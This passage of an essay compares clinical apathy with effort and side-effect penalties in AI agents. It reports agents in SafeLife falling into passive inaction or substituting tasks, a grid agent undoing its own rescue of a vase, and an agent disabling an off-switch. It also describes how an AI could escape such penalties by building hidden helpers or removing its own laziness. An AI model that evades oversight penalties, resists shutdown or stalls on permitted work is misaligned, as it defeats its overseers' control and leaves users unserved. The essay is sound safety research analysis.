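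Anticipating the green light earned more than reacting to it. When healthy people anticipated, half of their movements came too early and lost 10 pence. The rest typically came about 63 milliseconds after green, when the reward was about 80 pence, so anticipating earned them roughly 35 pence on average. Waiting for green and then reacting took about 280 milliseconds and earned 9 pence. Healthy people anticipated on 42% of trials, and did so more often as the session went on. KD anticipated on 8% and showed no sign of learning to do it more.

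### What dopamine drugs changed

Adam and colleagues gave KD a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and tested him again an hour later. He then looked at the rewarded side 27 milliseconds sooner than the other side. In the traffic-light task, his early movements rose from 14% at the start of the session to 43% at the end. The same dose had no such effect on 12 healthy people in a placebo-controlled test.

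He took levodopa for several months, and his apathy improved moderately. His doctors then stopped the drug for four weeks before starting him on ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. The table shows his average earnings in the traffic-light task:

| Treatment | Pence per trial |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Levodopa, after 24 weeks | 23.2 |
| None, after stopping levodopa | 13.7 |
| Ropinirole | 27.3 |

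On ropinirole, KD talked more freely, took more interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His score for lack of initiative and interest fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range.

If the objective is pence per trial, KD passes the first part of the diagnostic test for a learning trap, because an active policy was available to him and earned almost twice as much as waiting. But an agent that escapes a trap should keep using the better policy. KD went back to waiting when he stopped taking levodopa, despite months of experience with anticipating. The drug must therefore have done more than help him discover that anticipating earned more. It probably restored some of the influence that money had on his actions, or made it easier for him to act.

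The traffic-light task doesn't show which, and KD may have avoided anticipating because he disliked the risk of a fine. Adam and colleagues point out that risk can't explain the first task, which had no fines. KD was also only one patient, and he had no placebo sessions of his own, although his old behaviour returned without levodopa, which makes practice or natural recovery an unlikely explanation for the change.

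Dopamine drugs don't help everyone with apathy. In their Parkinson's paper, Le Heron and colleagues mention one trial in which a drug similar to ropinirole reduced apathy after brain surgery, and another in which a second drug of this type made no significant difference. Béreau and colleagues suggest that apathy in earlier Parkinson's disease responds to dopamine drugs to some extent, but that apathy accompanying mental decline late in the disease no longer does.

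*Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* suggests that dopamine may both raise the value of rewards and make effort less of a deterrent. Either change would make a patient do more, so even when a dopamine drug works, its success doesn't show whether the patient had been giving too little weight to reward or too much to effort.

### Weak expectations about what an action will achieve

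Hezemans and colleagues propose that apathetic people have only weak expectations about the outcomes of their actions. This explanation does not assume that patients misjudge reward or effort. Someone may want a tidy kitchen and not mind the work, but never start because they have only a vague sense of what half an hour's cleaning would achieve.

The apple task is poorly suited to testing this idea because it makes the outcome of each squeeze as clear as possible. Participants practised every level of force, saw the exact number of apples on offer and nearly always succeeded. Most everyday activities have less certain results. If people have only a vague expectation of a reward, it might also count for less in their decisions. Fitting the choice model would then give a low reward weight even for someone who cared about the reward as much as others do.

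### Do these patients resemble penalised agents?

None of these clinical studies compares apathetic patients with artificial agents that lose points for effort. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues come closest, drawing on algorithms from AI research to distinguish habits from planned actions, but they don't discuss effort penalties in those algorithms. Any closer analogy has to be inferred from the clinical findings.

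An agent's best policy is the same whether the designer halves every task reward or doubles the penalty weight λ, just as the two patients in the choice model would refuse the same offers if they chose consistently. A designer who penalises effort too heavily has given effort too much weight rather than reward too little. That distinction matters a great deal for treating patients, but because it doesn't change the agent's best policy, the evidence for a low reward weight in patients doesn't count against the analogy.

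The pattern of refusals fits an effort penalty less well. Raising λ penalizes high-effort tasks most, so the agent should give those up before easy tasks with the same reward. But apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease were most likely to differ from other patients on easy offers with small rewards. A fixed penalty for any action, like the one on each tool call, would match this better than a penalty that grows with effort.

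A more serious difference between patients and artificial agents is that the agents are prompted to act. A reinforcement-learning agent has to pick an action at every step, even if that action is "do nothing", and a language model starts work when it receives a request. Patients with auto-activation deficit can often do what they are asked but struggle to start without being asked. Bonnelle and colleagues note that a strong enough outside incentive or request can overcome this inertia.

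The apple task therefore leaves out much of the problem, because it prompts patients for a decision 180 times. Le Heron and colleagues make a similar point about their patients with small vessel disease, who squeezed normally once they had accepted an offer. They suggest that external cues may have bypassed the impairment, and recommend testing prompts and familiar routines as a treatment. The fishing game that healthy volunteers played had no prompts, and a version for patients could show how often they act without being made an offer.

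## Effort aversion as a proposed safety measure

Some people have suggested deliberately giving AI systems something like clinical apathy. They worry that a capable AI might seek more money, computing power and protection against being switched off, because these would help it achieve almost any goal more reliably. In *Laziness in AI*, Henage (2022) notes that ordinary people rarely pursue power this way, and credits their dislike of hard work.

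Henage suggests that at any moment, half of the AI's remaining utility (its total score) should depend on avoiding hard work for the next hour. The AI secures 50% of the total after one easy hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. If the reward for its task stays the same size, the AI can get around this by waiting, because by the eleventh hour working hard puts less than 0.05% of the total at risk.

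Jon Garcia, commenting on Henage's post, proposed measuring laziness in joules. An AI that values smiling faces could speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles, but speaking kindly takes much less energy. Other forum proposals would give a system a resource budget. A street-lighting controller, for example, could earn points for keeping the light within a useful range and lose points for all the resources it uses, including any it buys with money it has made.

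### Thinking as a cost

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* gives a stronger argument. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts on, so its thinking uses physical hardware. If it loses points for computation, searching for a better plan lowers its score, and at some point more searching would lower the score by more than a better plan is likely to raise it.

The post compares this to a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as they like but cashes in only the best one. If the best so far is *x*, the expected gain from one more ticket is

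$$\int_x^1 (u - x)\,du = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2}.$$

If each ticket costs *c*, the player should stop once *x* reaches 1 − √(2*c*). When *c* is above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

Now let each ticket be a plan, and suppose that the 1% of plans with the highest numbers are dangerous, because they score so well by seizing resources. The table shows what happens in one search:

| Price per plan | Stops at | Average plans examined | Average value of chosen plan | Chance that it is dangerous |
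|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 2% |
| Above 0.5 | Never starts | 0 | None | 0% |

With an effort penalty of 0.02, the agent gives up about a tenth of the value and cuts the risk from 100% to 5%. It is still maximising its total score, so it has no reason to change its own stopping rule. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar rule for multi-agent systems, in which each agent stops planning when the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost.

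The table makes the idea look safer than it is. It assumes the agent examines plans at random, whereas a capable planner looks in promising directions first and might find a dangerous plan on its second try. The risk also can't fall below 1% unless the agent stops searching, and a 1% risk per search becomes a 63% risk over 100 searches.

A penalty on thinking may also discourage useful thinking. An agent that stops early may not notice that its plan would hurt someone, just as the language models in earlier experiments guessed when they should have checked. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* adds that a designer would struggle to separate the computation used to choose a plan from the computation used to carry it out. A penalty on both would favour simple plans, and an agent given a set of hard puzzles might do best by giving up immediately.

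### Lacking drive and being held back

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes an agent that merely lacks drive from one that loses points for over-optimising. The first accepts any plan that is good enough, so it has no reason to reject an easy plan that transforms the world. A safe design has to make that plan score worse than a modest one.

An effort penalty steers an agent from a dangerous plan to a modest one only if the dangerous plan takes much more effort. Suppose a modest plan is worth 0.6 points and takes 1 unit of effort, while a dangerous one is worth 1 point and takes 10. With a penalty weight of λ, the plans score 0.6 − λ and 1 − 10λ, and doing nothing scores 0. The modest plan scores highest when λ is between about 0.044 and 0.6. Below that range the agent picks the dangerous plan, and above it the agent does nothing.

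If the dangerous plan takes only 1.5 units, the range disappears. The agent then picks the dangerous plan at any weight below about 0.67 and does nothing at any weight above it.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the related problem that a smarter system gets more done with the same effort. If every plan in the first example came to take a hundredth of the effort, then at a weight of 0.3 the dangerous plan would score 0.97 and the modest one 0.597, so the system would no longer choose the modest plan. The designer would have to keep raising the weight as the system improved.

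Measuring energy more carefully doesn't prevent large effects, because a plan can change much of the world with little energy, for example by persuading people to do things. If the penalty covers all energy wasted anywhere, the agent might even do best by putting out the stars, since most of the energy they radiate goes unused.

### Getting something else to do the work

The website's main objection is that a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant would do so. A shorter page on the same site, *Can we just make it lazy?*, says a lazy AI could similarly build a harder-working one, or "cure" its own laziness if it found an easy way.

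This would be task substitution if building the helper carried a smaller penalty than the task. Let *W* be the penalty for doing the task itself, *D* the penalty for setting up the helper, and *H* the penalty that the helper's work would carry if the agent had done it. If the objective counts a share *s* of the helper's work, delegating scores better when

$$D + sH < W.$$

If *W* = 10, *D* = 2 and *H* = 40, the agent's penalty for doing the task itself is 10 points. The penalty for delegating is 2 points if the objective excludes the helper's work and 42 if it includes all of it. The agent does the task itself as long as the objective counts more than a fifth of the helper's work.

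It is harder to deter an agent from building a helper that can do many tasks. Suppose the penalty is 500 points for building the helper and 10 points for each task the agent does itself. If the objective doesn't count the helper's work, the agent loses fewer points by building the helper when it has more than 50 tasks to do. An agent with one short task has much less reason to build a helper than one with years of work ahead, unless the agent is so capable that building one is easy.

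Delegation is sometimes efficient rather than just a way to avoid effort. *History Matters* (2026) models a chain of agents in which each can do a task, hand it down at a smaller cost, or do nothing at no cost. The less capable agents do simple tasks at lower cost, so handing those down is efficient. But each agent's reward subtracts only its own cost, so an agent might also delegate a task when doing so raises the total cost.

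A penalty that counts everyone's work is difficult to specify. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* notes that it should cover computation by the agent's helpers and successors, but not all future human thinking. A helper might also hide its work. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong adds that a penalty for building a helper works only if it exceeds the penalty the agent would face without a helper.

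A second reply is that even a flawed penalty may keep the agent from finding the loophole. Before the agent has delegated anything, thinking still lowers its score, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If most such plans don't involve a helper, it will probably miss the loophole. According to the post, however, this protection weakens over many decisions. To keep the total chance of finding the loophole below 1% over 1,000 decisions, the chance per decision would have to be below about 0.001%. Once the agent has escaped the penalty, it goes back to searching as hard as it can.

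The website also predicts that training an AI to be lazy would be only a surface patch, which would not survive in a system capable of curing cancer. It gives no experimental evidence for this prediction or for the self-protection argument. The post's author feels weakly to moderately positive about the research direction but doesn't expect a simple version to work reliably.

### Penalising side effects instead

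A designer can penalise what the agent changes, instead of how hard it works. This deals more directly with the low-effort catastrophe, but the designer has to decide what to compare the world with. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compared three baselines:

| Baseline | Comparison | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent acted | The agent stops changes that would have happened anyway |
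| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent does nothing now | The agent stops acting when someone depends on it |

In one small grid world, an agent earned a point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the inaction baseline counted an unbroken vase as a side effect. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

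The stepwise baseline fixes this but never penalizes doing nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes its "hands off the wheel" because that seems least disruptive.

Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. The method subtracts

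$$\lambda \times \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{do nothing}) \rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\text{do nothing})},$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The other goals can be random. In these experiments, five were enough to discourage side effects.

Reaching the main goal earned 1 point and ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. This made the fraction in the formula 1 and the reward for finishing 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 the agent kept 0.33 points, but above λ = 1 finishing would have lost it points, so it never finished. Step penalties can have the opposite effect and make an agent end a run early.

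No penalty weight λ worked in all five grid worlds for one version of the agent. It compared each action with a single step of inaction, so its penalty barely reflected that disabling the off-switch would prevent a shutdown two steps later. The agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it never reached the goal in the other worlds. A version that measured the side effect better, by looking nine steps ahead, had a workable range of weights and passed all five tests at λ = 0.67.

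### Where caution became inaction in SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test, based on a grid of cells that live, die and multiply according to simple rules. The agent creates patterns in blue squares or removes red cells, while fragile green patterns grow nearby. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns, and the researchers measure side effects by the damage to them. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

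Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a simple penalty of λ points for each cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* later reported a sweep over penalty weights on SafeLife, using the score

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}.$$

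An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero. Applying the same formula to Wainwright and Eckersley's published averages, with side effects on green patterns only, gives the scores in the last column:

| Task | λ | Task completed | Side effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, no spawners | 0 | 76% | 27% | 26 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 21% | 33 |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% | 36 |
| | 1.5 | 49% | 12% | 24 |
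| | 2 | 53% | 10% | 31 |
| Removal, spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 23 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 7 |
| | 1 | 29% | 10% | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | −1 |
| Creation, spawners | 0 | 48% | 27% | −15 |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 22% | −15 |
| | 1 | 29% | 23% | −24 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 7% | −12 |

The penalty works at some weights on the removal task when there are no spawners. At a weight of 1, side effects fall by about 30% and the agent completes almost as much of the task as it does without the penalty. With spawners, every increase in the weight lowers the score, and at 1.5 the agent is safe only because it does almost nothing.

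The starting-state baseline explains much of this difference. Yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, and the agent loses points for each one. At a weight of 0.5, the agent on the removal task spent nearly the whole run destroying them, an example of task substitution. Finishing a level also moved the agent to a new one with new penalties, so it had a reason to stay where it was.

On levels without spawners, an agent skilled enough to remove red cells without disturbing green ones would earn points and lose none, whatever the penalty weight. Doing nothing is therefore not the best policy where this is possible. Agents that became passive on these levels probably lacked the skill to act carefully, so better training might help more than a lower penalty weight.

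In the sweep that Weights & Biases published, no penalty weight gave a useful compromise between safety and performance on tasks with spawners. Every agent on the creation task scored below zero. On the removal task, the weight made little difference until about 0.35, where performance collapsed. Side effects fell only at weights high enough that the agent had stopped doing the task, and at the weights in between, both safety and performance suffered.

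The sweep also varied the discount factor for the navigation task, in which the agent only has to find an exit. This had little effect on the score, and no agent reliably learned to avoid the fragile patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley's navigation results were worse. A weight of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

In the creation task, a higher discount factor could itself cause inaction. The agent gains points when it makes a pattern and loses them if it later destroys the pattern by accident. If it weighs the gain and the later loss equally, it has little reason to make the pattern. The pedestrians, by contrast, stood still because they gave later penalties too little weight.

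### A better measure of side effects

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility on SafeLife with a single automatically generated goal. They tuned the method on the easy creation task and then used the same settings on three others. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary PPO agent:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
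|---|---|---|
| Creation, easy | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Removal | About the same | About 75% |
| Creation, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Creation, spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The method did well on the creation task with spawners, where the agent usually earned no reward under the simple penalty. This result is the best evidence here that a penalty can reduce side effects without making an agent passive, and that a weight chosen on one task can work on others.

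The workable range still had an upper limit. In a separate test on the easy creation task, a weight of 0.1 kept 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at 1 and 5. Turner and colleagues tested only these four weights, so the results don't show exactly where the limit lies.

An agent can also get around the attainable utility penalty by delegating. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do in future. An agent might therefore build a powerful helper while limiting its own options so that its measured ability stays the same. Under the stepwise baseline, it could then do nothing and incur no further penalty while the helper acts. The SafeLife agents couldn't build helpers, so those experiments didn't test for this problem.

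### Setting the weight without knowing the range

The penalty's weight must be high enough to remove the danger but low enough for the agent to be useful. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, suggests starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it slowly until the agent chooses a plan that is useful enough. In the example with three plans, the agent would start acting at a weight of 0.6, well above the 0.044 at which the dangerous plan becomes the best one.

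This works only if the measure assigns a much larger impact to catastrophes than to useful plans. It also suits an agent that already understands the consequences of its plans, because one that is still learning could get stuck doing nothing at the high starting weight, as the pendulum agents did. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli instead raised their weight gradually during training. A designer could combine the two approaches by training the agent with a low weight in a harmless simulation, then starting with a high weight in the real world.

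Experiments with language models suggest that a workable range exists for some specific harms. Li and Shi trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as not repeating a request after a refusal. Agents rewarded only for success broke the rules in nearly every run. When Li and Shi penalized violations and applied the rest of their training method, almost all runs were free of violations and success remained high.

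*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a more modest trade-off among agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours cut the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of requests that agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. If both figures cover the same requests, harmful favours fell from 34 to 17 per 100 requests and harmless ones rose from about 43 to 54.

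In both experiments, the researchers could specify in advance which actions were harmful, so they could check directly whether the penalty weight was high enough. Designers have no such check for harms that nobody has listed, which effort and side-effect penalties are meant to cover.
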